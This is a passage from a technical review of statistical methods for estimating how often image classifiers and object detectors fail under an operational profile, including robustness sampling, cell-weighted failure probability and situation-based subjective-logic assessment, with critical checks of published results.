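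If the region contains no errors, the levels rise slowly but never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen threshold and report zero. A reported zero means that the true value is probably below the threshold, but it isn't a proof.

They tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 properties but not the other 328. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Simple sampling with 10 billion draws per property missed the 8 rarest failures and took about three minutes per run, compared with three seconds for splitting. The method also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, which was far too large for the exact proofs of the time. Each estimate took five to fifteen minutes.

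Those estimates are reliable only if the copies spread out properly. Webb and colleagues found that colour photographs needed more moves per round than handwritten digits, which have about a quarter as many input values. Splitting also relies on scores that rise gradually towards an error, so it can miss a small pocket of errors surrounded by confidently correct answers, similar to those Szegedy and colleagues described.

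Zhao's survey of 15 papers on estimation includes methods that give a guaranteed margin instead of a best estimate. A common tool is Hoeffding's inequality. It states that, with n independent samples, the chance that the true error probability exceeds the observed share of errors by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). A margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence requires about 15,000 samples, and a margin of one in 10,000 requires about 150 million.

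### Proofs that cover part of a region

A partial proof can bound the probability of error. If a prover shows that the network is correct throughout part of the region, and ω gives that part probability c, then the probability of error is at most 1 − c, because every error lies in the remainder. Dong and colleagues suggest using partial proofs in this way, but their text sets the error to the proved share instead of the unproved one. This must be a slip, since a more complete proof would then mean a higher error.

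The bound works well in few dimensions but badly for images. If the region is a square and the proof covers a smaller square with 90% of its width, c is 81% and the error is at most 19%. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, a proof that covers 99% of the radius covers 0.99⁷⁸⁴ of the region under uniform noise, or about 0.04%, and the bound is 99.96%. A tester can do better by sampling the unproved part or by using the prover's bounds on the network's outputs. *PROVEN* (2018) uses such bounds from a worst-case proof to derive a guarantee that holds with a stated probability when the noise is Gaussian or consists of independent bounded changes. This takes almost no extra computation and considerably increases the certified radius, even when the permitted risk is small.

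### Labels for perturbed images

Testers can reuse an image's label for its perturbed versions only if the perturbations don't change the correct label. Yang and colleagues gave a reason to expect that they don't. They call a dataset r-separated if any two images with different labels are at least 2r apart, where distance means the largest difference at any pixel. They measured the smallest distance between images with different labels in four datasets.

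| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Smallest distance between differently labelled training images | Half that distance (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Larger photographs (Restricted ImageNet) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

If ε is smaller than r, the regions around two differently labelled images cannot overlap, so no perturbed image gets two labels. Dong and colleagues set the radius just below r, at 0.3 for the digits and 0.1 for the small photographs. They describe r as three to seven times the usual radius, but in Yang and colleagues' work that factor applies to 2r, the whole distance. For house numbers, r is only one and a half times the usual radius.

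The argument has gaps. Yang and colleagues had to remove a few training images to get these figures, including a house number that appears twice with different labels. Adding images to a sample can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish separation for all images that might occur. Some datasets also lack this separation. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 other datasets and found that five contain examples with very similar features but different labels.

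Separation also depends on conditions such as weather. Suppose that in clear weather the images of a "30" sign and an "80" sign differ by 0.6 at some pixel. Fog that cuts contrast to a twentieth of its clear-weather level would reduce this difference to 0.03. A value of r measured on clear images would therefore be far too large in fog.

### Noise, weather and what people can see

The default choice for ω is uniform noise, which makes every image in the region equally likely. Uniform noise is easy to sample but unlike most disturbances a camera encounters. It changes each pixel independently, so its effects largely cancel out, whereas fog, blur or low sun change many pixels together.

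Networks can do much worse under natural changes. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, applied blur, changes in brightness and other realistic disturbances to microscope images of bowel tissue. A standard network, ResNet-18, classified 90.68% of the undisturbed images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.03% under changes in colour saturation, 66.03% when the image was out of focus and 40.20% under motion blur. A larger, more accurate network scored only 40.74% under motion blur. The robustness figures depend on how strong the disturbances are and how often each strength occurs. An assessor would have to take both from the operational profile.

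Natural changes such as blur can alter a pixel by far more than r, so separation no longer guarantees that the original label applies. A strong enough blur leaves nothing to recognise. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set the limit by experiment, on the principle that a change that doesn't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect the network's.

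The researchers measured each change by its effect on a viewer, because the same setting, such as extra brightness, can improve a dark image and degrade a bright one. Their measure of visual change is 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the picture. Otherwise it is 1 minus an established index of how much visual information survives. They started from 50 image transformations, used a checklist of computer vision hazards to select those relevant to safety, and tested eight, including frost, defocus, contrast and brightness. About 2,000 people then tried to recognise cars in the altered pictures.

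For frost, the results produced two requirements. For astuteness, the network's accuracy must not fall for visual changes of up to 0.84. For plain robustness, the share of its answers that stay the same must not fall for changes of up to 0.91. The "dog" classifier would pass both, since its accuracy is equally poor with and without frost. The requirements therefore complement an absolute accuracy target but can't replace one. Hu and colleagues checked 13 leading image classifiers and found reliability gaps that existing methods had missed.

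Human perception determines which changes to include but not how often they occur. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) handle an unknown ω by defining a set of admissible distributions and reporting the lowest robustness that any of them produces. The result lies between ordinary probabilistic robustness and worst-case robustness, and equals the latter if the set includes distributions concentrated on a single point. To search the set, they train a small network to generate the most damaging random perturbations. With a perturbation radius of 0.063, a ResNet-18 trained on small colour photographs kept 97.21% of its correct answers under uniform noise, 76.29% under the learned noise and none under the strongest attack.

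A search of this kind may not find the worst distribution. In the same study, noise that could vary only with the label reduced the score to 64.88%, whereas noise that could also vary with the image reduced it only to 76.27%. Allowing more variation should never make the worst case milder, so the second search must have missed a distribution at least 11 points worse. An assessor can use the result as a warning that testing with uniform noise overstates robustness, but not as a guaranteed lower bound.

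### Comparing ways to train a network

Developers can make a network more robust through adversarial training, in which they attack the network during training and teach it the right answers for the altered images. Other methods use random noise, which is closer to what probabilistic robustness measures. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models across seven datasets and ten network designs. It measured accuracy on unaltered images, robustness to random noise and to four attacks, training time, and how well robustness carried over from training to test images.

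The table below lists some of their results for ResNet-18 on small colour photographs. The noise columns count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, while the attack column counts all test images.

| Training | Accuracy | Noise, radius 0.03 | Noise, radius 0.1 | Strongest attack | Seconds per training pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 61.65% | 0% | 3 |
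| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 82.32% | 0% | 3 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 96.59% | 46.34% | 30 |
| Adversarial, adapted to random noise (AT-PR) | 86.35% | 99.68% | 97.01% | 44.01% | 160 |

Adversarial training usually gave better robustness to random noise than the methods designed for that purpose, and Zhang and colleagues suggest there may be little practical need for separate methods. However, noise-based training preserved more accuracy and generalized better to new images.

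Adversarial training's loss of accuracy may affect the failure rate more than its gain in robustness. If images misclassified without noise stay misclassified with it, then at radius 0.03 the standard network fails on 5.15% + 94.85% × 2.36% = 7.4% of noisy images and the adversarially trained one on 16.5%. At radius 0.1, the standard network fails on 41.5% and the adversarially trained one on 19.0%. A developer can't choose between them without knowing how much noise to expect in the camera's images. The average also hides differences between images. At radius 0.03, about one in ten images that the standard network classifies correctly has more than a 1% chance of being misclassified when noise is added.

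More recent work brings the two kinds of training closer together. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, prove a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. They express it through the divergence between two distributions, but most of the terms cancel, leaving

probability of error ≤ (average loss under random perturbation) / (smallest loss at any misclassified point)

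With cross-entropy, the denominator is at least 0.69, so an average loss of 0.01 guarantees an error probability below 1.5%. The average loss in a region therefore limits the failure rate, unlike the worst-case loss, although guaranteeing a rate of one in a million would require an average loss below 0.0000007. Training to improve the bound leads to a form of adversarial training that gives less weight to the most extreme examples. In the reported experiments, this consistently improved robustness to random perturbations.

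### Random conditions and deliberate attackers

The standard network in PRBench keeps 97.64% of its correct answers under random noise, but an attack that takes ten steps along the network's gradients reduces its accuracy to 0.01%. Webb and colleagues note that adversarial examples may occupy a set of probability zero, in which case no amount of sampling would find them. A low probability of error under natural conditions therefore does not limit how often an attacker can succeed.

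Including attacks in the operational profile doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one sign in 10,000 carries a manipulation that works half the time. Attacks then cause 50 errors per million signs, even if natural conditions cause only one per billion. But the share of manipulated signs isn't stable like the frequency of rain, because attackers who learn of a weakness can exploit it everywhere at once.

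A proof that a region contains no adversarial examples holds against attackers only within that region. A printed sticker changes a few pixels completely, which takes the image far outside a radius of 0.03. To support a security claim, the assessor has to specify what an attacker can physically do and then use worst-case tests or proofs for those actions.

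## Adding up local results into a failure probability for the network

A tester who has measured the probability of error in thousands of small regions still has no figure for the network as a whole. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, and later Dong and colleagues obtain one by dividing the space of all possible inputs into small cells and weighting each cell's error rate by the operational profile. The cells neither overlap nor leave gaps, so

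pmi = Σᵢ Opᵢ · λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell.

If four cells receive 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the inputs, and a network fails on 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 4% of the inputs in them, respectively, the pmi is 0.38%. More than half of that comes from the last cell, although it receives only 5% of the inputs. The average cell error, which is the unweighted average of the four error rates, is 1.28%. The two measures would be equal if every cell received the same share of inputs.

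The equation is correct because it only splits the integral that defines pmi into pieces. The hard part is estimating a weight and an error rate for every cell.

### A worked example on a square

Both papers demonstrate the method on the unit-square problem, which Siemens set for a student competition in 2021. One player chooses a shape inside the square and a probability distribution over the square, then draws points from this distribution. Points inside the shape are red and the others are green. The other player trains a classifier on these points and must give an upper bound on the probability that it misclassifies the next one. The colours stand for traffic lights. Labelling a red point green could cause an accident, while the opposite mistake only causes delay. The competition rules suggest that a bound of one in 1,000 or lower could be enough for some safety-related uses.

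Zhao and colleagues first choose a cell size small enough for each cell to have a single correct label. The smallest distance they find between points of different colours is 0.004013, so they use a cell size of 0.004, which gives 62,500 cells. They estimate the weights using kernel density estimation.

To measure the error rate in a cell they need its true label, and they distinguish three cases:

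- A normal cell contains recorded points of one colour, and that colour becomes the cell's label.
- An empty cell contains no recorded points. The tester draws random points from it, runs the network on them, and takes the network's most frequent answer as the true label.
- A cross-boundary cell contains recorded points of both colours. The tester sets its error rate to 1, the worst possible value.

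In normal and empty cells, the tester estimates the error rate by simple Monte Carlo sampling with n points. The estimate λ̂ is the share of points the network mislabels, and its variance is λ̂(1 − λ̂)/(n − 1). If the network mislabels 20 of 1,000 points, the estimate is 2% with a standard error of 0.44 percentage points.

The last step puts the cells together. With E for an estimate and V for its variance, the formulas are

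E[pmi] = Σᵢ E[Opᵢ] · E[λᵢ]

V[pmi] = Σᵢ ( E[λᵢ]² · V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² · V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] · V[Opᵢ] )

In the first term of the variance, an uncertain weight matters only in cells where the network makes errors. In the second term, an uncertain error rate matters most in cells that receive many inputs. If the total roughly follows a normal distribution, the upper bound is E[pmi] + z · √V[pmi], with z = 1.96 for 97.5% confidence.

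For the competition problem, the average cell error is 0.002982, the pmi is 0.004891, and the 97.5% bound is 0.004899. The pmi is 1.64 times the average because the network makes most of its errors near the border between red and green, which runs through the part of the square where inputs are most frequent. At 0.04 seconds per cell, the calculation takes about 42 minutes.

### Seven assumptions

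Dong and colleagues list the assumptions behind the calculation, including one that they need only for images.

| Assumption | Purpose | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs with different true labels are at least a certain distance apart, and the data reveal this distance | Sets the cell size | New data may contain a closer pair |
| 2. The dataset is a random sample from the operational profile | Supplies the weights | Developers often balance their data |
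| 3. All inputs in a small enough cell share one true label | Allows one label per cell | The true border may run through the cell |
| 4. In every cell, the network does better than random guessing | Justifies the vote in empty cells | The network may be wrong throughout a cell |
| 5. Inputs are evenly spread within a cell | Tells the tester how to draw samples | Natural variation, such as changing light, is rarely even |
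| 6. All the weights and error rates are independent | Keeps the variance formula simple | Neighbouring weights tend to be wrong in the same direction |
| 7. The random choice of regions is the main source of uncertainty (images only) | Lets the assessor ignore errors in each weight and local result | The density estimate may be far off |

Dong and colleagues suggest monitoring the smallest distance between labels as new data arrive and redrawing the cells if it shrinks. They concede that independence is hard to justify, but they doubt that any method with weaker assumptions is equally rigorous.

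The independence assumption makes the bound look more precise than it is. Because the kernel is much wider than a cell, the weights of neighbouring cells tend to be too high or too low together. For example, 400 neighbouring cells, each with a weight of 0.00002 and an error rate of one half, together contribute 0.4% to the pmi. If each weight has a standard error of 5% and the errors in the weights are independent, they mostly cancel, and the standard error of the total is 0.001 percentage points. If they all go in the same direction, it is 0.02 percentage points, twenty times as much. *More Agents, More Reliable?* avoids this calculation by using a few broad subdomains instead of thousands of cells, and by carrying the range of possible weights through to the final claim.

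The competition problem also gives reason to doubt assumptions 1 and 3. A border that crosses the square from one side to the other passes through at least 250 cells. If points can occur right up to the border on both sides, each of those cells contains both colours, even if the recorded data don't show it yet. The rule for cross-boundary cells sets their error rate to 1, so 250 cells of average weight would contribute 0.4 percentage points, nearly as much as the entire estimated pmi.

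### The bound is lower than the observed error rate

The network in the example misclassified 1.80% of the points held out from training, 3.7 times the upper bound of 0.49% on its pmi. Under Siemens's rules, all the points come from the same distribution, so the held-out error rate and the pmi should estimate the same quantity. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap unless the held-out set was very small. With 1,000 held-out points, a network with a true pmi of 0.49% would make 18 or more errors only about four times in a million.

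Dong and colleagues tried two more sets of points, one sparse and one dense, and the held-out error rate was above the bound for both.

| Dataset | Held-out error | Average cell error | pmi | 97.5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition example | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

They attribute the low cell errors to the robustness of these networks, and describe the pmi as a middle point between the average cell error and the held-out error. But if the data follow the profile, the held-out error already estimates the pmi, so there is no reason to expect the pmi to fall between the two.

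Poor weights can't explain the discrepancy either. The sparse dataset's profile is nearly flat, so weighting hardly changes its result, yet its held-out error is almost ten times the bound. The cell error rates must therefore be too low, and the likely cause is the way the method labels empty cells. Even 10,000 recorded points would leave at least 84% of the 62,500 cells empty. In an empty cell, the network's majority answer counts as correct, so a network that is wrong everywhere in the cell gets an error rate of zero. With two colours, the measured error rate of an empty cell can't exceed one half.

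For example, suppose the true border is a vertical line and the network has learned one 0.02 too far to the left. It then mislabels every point between the two lines, so its true pmi is 2% if points are equally likely everywhere. If all the cells there are empty and the network's line runs down the middle of a column of cells, the vote finds errors only in that column, where half of each cell gets the minority answer. The estimated pmi is 0.2%, and it would be the same if the network's line were in the right place. In empty cells, then, the estimate depends on how much of the network's border runs through them, not on whether the border is in the right place.

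The pattern across the three datasets fits this explanation. The held-out error is 9.6 times the bound for the sparse points, which leave the most cells empty, and 1.5 times the bound for the dense points.

Assumption 4 excludes such cells when there are two labels, but it does so by assuming that the errors an assessor is looking for don't exist. With ten labels, it doesn't exclude all of them. If a network gives the right label in 30% of a cell and the same wrong label in 60%, it does better than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time, but the vote still picks the wrong label. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong if there are regions where the network performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label cells there.

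Human labelling would work, but it would use up much of the method's saving in labels. Suppose an assessor picks 300 empty cells at random, with heavier cells more likely to be picked, and people confirm the network's vote in all of them. With 95% confidence, wrongly labelled cells then make up at most about 1% of the weight of the empty cells. Reducing this to 0.1% takes about 3,000 labels, the same as the number of error-free test points needed to show directly that the pmi is below 0.1%. The method can save labels when used to find errors inside cells whose true label is known, but not when used to find cells that the network gets entirely wrong.

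The published bounds also have a smaller problem. Both papers report a variance of 0.000004 for the competition example, which implies a standard deviation of 0.002 and would put the bound at 0.0088, not the printed 0.0049. The printed bounds for all three datasets follow from the formula only if the column headed "variance" contains standard deviations. That reading is also more plausible, since adding up tens of thousands of small independent errors should give a very small spread. Even a bound of 0.0088 would be less than half the held-out error rate for the competition example.

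### From cells to sampled regions

Images have too many pixels for a grid of cells. In 2021 Zhao and colleagues therefore divided the compressed latent space into cells, ranked these by their probability under the profile, and tested only the most probable ones. They tested 170,000 cells for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 23,000 for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each cell, they sampled many images and averaged the error rates of the pixel regions around them. They estimated a pmi of 3.65% for the digits and 23.4% for the photographs.

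The assessor must also assign an error rate to untested cells. Zhao and colleagues suggest either the worst case of 1 or the average error rate of the tested cells. Assuming the worst case is safe but requires much more testing. If the tested cells cover 99% of the profile, the untested 1% adds one percentage point to the pmi, so an assessor claiming one error in 10,000 inputs has to cover more than 99.99%.

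Dong and colleagues replaced the ranking with random sampling. They use each recorded image's density in the latent space as its weight wᵢ, and put a region around the decoded image. From the resulting list they draw k regions at random, allowing repeats, and estimate each region's error rate λᵢ by multilevel splitting. The pmi is the weighted average

pmi ≈ Σᵢ wᵢλᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

with variance

V = (1 / (k − 1)) · ( Σᵢ wᵢλᵢ² / Σᵢ wᵢ − pmi² )

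The local results in this average can differ greatly. Around one selected photograph, a network with standard training had an error rate of 41.8% within a radius of 0.1. After adversarial training, the error rate around the selected photograph was 2 in 10²², far too small to affect a pmi. A formal verification tool could not prove either region free of errors.

The results for whole networks, alongside their ordinary test errors, were as follows.

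| Network | Radius | Regions | Test error | pmi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, standard training | 0.3 | 70,000 | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 0.3 | 70,000 | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Photographs, standard training | 0.1 | 25,000 | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Photographs, adversarial training | 0.1 | 25,000 | 16.28% | 9.68% |

Assessing one network takes about 8 hours for digits and 47 for photographs, at the reported 0.43 and 6.74 seconds per region respectively.

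Dong and colleagues take these results as a sign that adversarial training makes both networks more reliable. For the photographs, however, the test error almost doubles. The pmi is calculated assuming uniform noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, so if the camera's images contain no such noise, a developer who relies on the pmi will choose the network that makes more mistakes.

The digit results are hard to believe for a different reason. The pmi of the standard network is about a fiftieth of its test error. Zhao and colleagues had earlier put the pmi of a digit network with the same training and test errors at 3.65%, which is 77 times as high. The two calculations used different regions and sampling, but the gap is so large that an assessor can't use either number without knowing which choices produced it.

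### Counting the profile twice

Multiplying by the density looks like a mistake. Under assumption 2, the recorded images are a random sample from the profile, so they need no weights. Common kinds of image already appear more often in the sample, and multiplying by the density counts their frequency twice.

Imagine two equally large parts of the latent space. One contains 90% of the images and the network fails on 0.1% of them. The other contains 10% and the network fails on 5%. The true pmi is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. In a sample of 1,000 regions, 900 come from the first part and have nine times the weight of the 100 from the second. The weighted average is

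(900 × 9 × 0.1% + 100 × 1 × 5%) / (900 × 9 + 100 × 1) = 0.16%

which is less than a third of the true value. The plain average of the 1,000 regions is 0.59%, as it should be.

Density weights would be right if the regions were evenly spread over the space, like the cells of the square. In general, the correct weight is the profile's density divided by the dataset's density. This ratio is 1 everywhere if the dataset is a random sample from the profile. Under Dong and colleagues' assumptions, therefore, the plain average they plot for comparison is a better estimate of the pmi than the weighted average.

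The choice matters most for the digits. Dong and colleagues report that the plain average for the standard network was higher than its test error of 2.35%, whereas the weighted average was 0.047%. Weighting therefore reduced the result by a factor of at least 50. Dong and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence of a very uneven profile, but counting an uneven profile twice would also widen it. For the photographs, where the estimated density is flatter, the two averages were closer.

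Very uneven weights also make the variance formula underestimate the uncertainty. If 10 of 1,000 sampled regions have a weight of 100 and the other 990 have a weight of 1, the ten heavy regions carry about half the total weight. The weighted average is then about as uncertain as a plain average of 39 regions, provided that error rates don't depend on weight. Because the formula still divides by 999, its standard error is about a fifth of what it should be.

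A careful assessor would also check whether the list of regions includes images the network was trained on. There are 70,000 regions for the digits, which matches the number of images in the entire collection, and 60,000 of those are training images. The standard network misclassifies 0.51% of its training images, compared with 2.35% of its test images, so including regions around training images will tend to make it seem more reliable than it is.

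It also matters whether the regions are centred on real images or decoded ones. Decoded images are blurrier, which may make them easier or harder for the network to classify. Testing the network on each decoded image and its original would show how much difference this makes.

### Trials on two vehicles

Dong and colleagues also applied the sampled version to a simulated underwater vehicle and a physical ground robot. Both use YOLOv3, a network that finds and classifies objects in images. Because successive camera frames are so similar, in their safety argument they count as an input only the frame in which an object first comes into view. This makes it more reasonable to treat inputs as independent.

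The underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects in a water tank, including a pipe, a gas canister and its docking cage. The regions had a radius of 0.06, which the researchers estimated after removing images that showed several kinds of object, since these have no single label. Adversarial training reduced the estimated pmi, but it also lowered the network's mean average precision on test images from 0.92 to 0.85. Mean average precision measures detection quality, and a perfect score is 1.

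The loss was much larger on the ground robot, which had to recognise five traffic signs. Mean average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.81 on training images and 0.80 on test images. For one-way signs, it fell from 0.99 to 0.52 on test images. Dong and colleagues conclude from the pmi results that adversarial training can make a network less reliable if it reduces accuracy too much while improving robustness. The pmi was useful as a warning here, although the developers would also have noticed the problem from the drop in precision.

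These trials compare networks with each other but don't compare the estimated pmi with errors counted on later missions, so they can't show whether the estimate is accurate. In a separate test, Dong and colleagues compared the method with direct sampling on CORONET, a tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. CORONET is a decision tree with 11 inputs and three possible outputs. The estimate agreed with the result from 100,000 random samples. This is good evidence that the sampling works with few inputs, but it doesn't test the labels if both calculations take them from the same original cases.

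### Does robustness add anything to accuracy?

A tester with enough labelled images from the profile can estimate the pmi by counting errors. What, then, do cells and robustness measurements contribute?

Besides the saving in labelled images, Dong and colleagues argue that a reliability claim without robustness evidence isn't convincing for a technology known to be fragile. They summarise their position in the formula

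reliability = generalisability × robustness

where generalisability means how well the network handles new images, and robustness how well it handles small changes to them.

The formula works as a rough calculation of probabilities. Suppose a network classifies 99.5% of clean images correctly, and dirt on the lens makes it get a fifth of those wrong. If dirt never turns a wrong answer into a right one, the network is right on 99.5% × 80% = 79.6% of dirty images and wrong on 20.4%. But 79.6% is its overall reliability only if every image is dirty. If 2% of images are dirty, the failure rate is 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 20.4% = 0.90%. And if the tester measured accuracy on representative images, some of which were dirty, multiplying by robustness would count the effect of dirt twice.

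Pai takes the opposite view, that robustness failures are part of generalisation error and not a separate factor. Generalisation error is the average loss on new inputs from the distribution the network will face. Pai proves that a binary classifier's generalisation error equals its failure probability if each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0. Generalisation error therefore already includes failures caused by noise or dirt, provided the distribution includes noise and dirt.

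Pai's argument comes from aviation, where engineers treat a lack of robustness in conventional software as a gap in the requirements. By analogy, a network that fails on slightly abnormal images shows that its developers described the operating conditions too narrowly. Pai proposes to include abnormal and extreme inputs in the description, and to split the resulting error into two parts that add up:

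generalisation error = part due to robustness failures + remainder

In the example, dirty images contribute 0.41 percentage points and clean images 0.49. Pai does not settle how to measure the first contribution in general, but suggests using the relative frequency of abnormal inputs that lead to failures.

The sum is the better guide for an assessor who needs a pmi, because it weights each disturbance by its frequency, which the product leaves out. Dong and colleagues' full equation can account for that frequency, since a cell's error rate depends on how inputs vary within the cell, but they assume the inputs are spread evenly.

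Robustness tests can still help when the recorded data contain too few examples of a disturbance. If 2% of a fleet's recorded images are dirty but the labelled test set contains only clean ones, the tester can add realistic dirt to the labelled images, measure the error rate, and give that rate a weight of 2%. This requires few new labels as long as people can still recognise what the altered images show. The method works only for disturbances whose frequency someone can find out. A fleet operator can record how often the lens is dirty, but not how often the next image will differ from a recorded one by uniform noise of up to 0.1 per pixel.

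## Adding up results by operating situation

People can recognise and count many conditions, like dirt on the lens. An assessor can therefore divide the ODD into situations, such as combinations of weather and time of day, instead of the space of images into tiny cells. The overall failure probability is the same weighted sum as before, with situations in place of cells. Situations are broad enough for testers to measure failure rates directly on labelled images, but the assessor has to assume that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation.

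Some networks clearly need their results divided by operating situation. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports very different performance in bright and dark conditions for TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps a taxiing aircraft follow the centre line of a runway.

### Opinions that include uncertainty

CUBICS, the framework of Herd and colleagues, uses subjective logic, which records how much evidence supports a probability. An opinion about whether a detector will find a person consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to one, plus a base rate a, the probability to assume without any evidence. After r successes and f failures,

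b = r / (r + f + W), d = f / (r + f + W), u = W / (r + f + W)

where W is the weight of the prior, usually 2. The expected probability of success is b + a·u.

An opinion about two outcomes corresponds to a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability, with parameters r + aW and f + (1 − a)W. An opinion about more than two outcomes, such as five kinds of weather, corresponds to a Dirichlet distribution. Suppose a detector finds 5 people and misses 17. Then b is 0.21, d is 0.71 and u is 0.083. With a base rate of one half, the expected probability of success is 0.25, and under the Beta distribution there is a 95% probability that the true value is between 10% and 44%.

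CUBICS gives each component a contract. Its assumptions are opinions about which situation the vehicle is in, and its guarantees are opinions about how well the component works in each situation. Deduction then combines the guarantees into a total, weighting each by the probability of its situation. Engineers can also act on the separate guarantees. If performance is poor and uncertainty is low, the network needs improvement, while adequate performance with high uncertainty means more tests are needed.

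### A test on driving images

Herd and colleagues trained a YOLOv12 object detector on BDD100K, a set of 100,000 annotated driving images, and tested it on the 10,000 validation images. They counted each person in an image as one trial and measured recall, the share of people the detector found. The table shows their published counts, along with counts for the remaining situations calculated by subtraction. The last column is an invented profile for a wet and foggy town.

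| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Share of people in BDD100K | Share in the foggy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 17.2% | 15% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 1.5% | 15% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.1% | 10% |
| All others | 13,120 | 6,891 | 65.6% | 81.2% | 60% |
| All people | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 100% | 100% |

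The pooled recall of 65.3% barely reflects the poor result in fog, because only 22 of the 24,650 people appear in fog at dawn or dusk. Herd and colleagues say recall looks adequate in this situation but more testing is needed. That is generous, since even the top of its range, 44%, is far below the clear-day figure. The evidence may also be weaker than 22 independent trials would provide, because several of these people may appear in the same image.

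The weighted total from CUBICS is also 65.3%. The two totals have to agree because the weights come from the same dataset as the recall figures. Multiplying each situation's recall by its share of the people and adding the results gives the number of people found divided by the number present, which is the pooled recall.

The division pays off when the weights come from somewhere else. In the foggy town, the expected recall is

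0.15 × 65.0% + 0.15 × 58.1% + 0.10 × 25.0% + 0.60 × 65.6% = 60.3%

The detector would miss about 40 people in every 100 instead of 35. Recall in fog is so uncertain that overall recall could be anywhere from 58.8% to 62.2%, even if all the other figures were exact.

These weights are shares of the people the car meets, not of driving time. If fog at dawn or dusk takes up 10% of driving time but the car meets half as many people per hour then as at other times, only 5.3% of the people it meets are in that situation. An assessor who takes the weights from weather records has to correct for this.

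### How uncertain is the total?

The weighted total has an uncertainty u of 0.00174, about 21 times the pooled figure of 0.000081. Expressed as a Beta distribution, the weighted total has a 95% range of about ±2.8 percentage points, compared with ±0.6 for the pooled result, which makes it 4.6 times as wide. Herd and colleagues attribute the difference to situations with few data and to uncertainty about how often each situation occurs, and they argue that the pooled figure can be overconfident.

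However, if the people in the dataset were a random sample of those the car will meet, the pooled range would already include both sources of uncertainty. An ordinary Bayesian calculation for the weighted total would give almost the same range as pooling. The extra uncertainty probably comes from the way deduction combines opinions. If it roughly averages their uncertainties, a situation with nᵢ of the n people has a weight of nᵢ/n and an uncertainty of about 2/nᵢ, so it adds about 2/n whatever its size. With about 21 situations, the total would be about 21 times the pooled uncertainty, and splitting the same data into more situations would increase it further.

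The wider range, about 62.6% to 68.1%, may still be too narrow if the dataset does not match the conditions of use. For example, it excludes the 60.3% expected in the foggy town.

### When the vehicle misjudges the situation

A vehicle in service can't always identify which situation it is in, so CUBICS splits each observation among the possible situations. If the vehicle's estimate is 80% for situation A and 20% for situation B when the detector fails, CUBICS adds 0.8 failures to the count for A and 0.2 to the count for B.

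This rule makes situations look more alike than they are. Suppose a detector misses 1% of people on clear days and 20% on rainy nights, and the two are equally common. A weather sensor gives two readings equally often. One means an 80% chance of a clear day and a 20% chance of a rainy night, and the other means the reverse. With enough data, the split counts give miss rates of 7.1% for clear days and 13.9% for rainy nights. The overall rate of 10.5% is correct for this mix, but if rainy nights made up 90% of the mix, the estimated overall rate would be 13.2% instead of the true 18.1%.

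The estimates are off because the rule doesn't use the failure itself as evidence about the situation. Misses are so much more common on rainy nights that if the detector misses someone while the sensor indicates a probable clear day, there is still an 83% chance that it is really a rainy night. A full Bayesian update would assign that share of the failure to rainy nights, whereas CUBICS assigns 20%. CUBICS did recover known failure rates when Herd and colleagues tested it in eight simulated situations over 5,000 cycles, but the true situation was always known, so CUBICS never had to split an observation between situations.

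Herd and colleagues tested mislabelling separately by moving up to half of the clear-day evidence into other situations. Situations with little data are very sensitive to this. Moving just 1% of the clear-day evidence into fog at dawn or dusk raises the expected recall there from 25% to 51% under the CUBICS formulas. It also lowers the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030, so the estimate becomes wrong and more confident. This conflicts with their conclusion that mislabelling mainly makes the situations look alike and doesn't produce overconfident results.

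### How finely to divide

Failure rates can also vary within a situation, for example between lit and unlit streets on rainy nights. If a detector at night misses 60% of people in dark clothes and 30% of other people, its overall miss rate is 36% where 20% of people wear dark clothes and 45% where half do.

Adding clothing as another condition solves this problem but multiplies the number of situations. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 combinations, most of which would contain no data. For those, CUBICS would rely on its prior, which gives an expected recall of 50%. The test set contained only one truck on a foggy night. The detector missed it, but the expected recall for that situation was still 33% because of the prior. For future work, Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical models, which would use evidence from related situations to improve estimates for rare ones.

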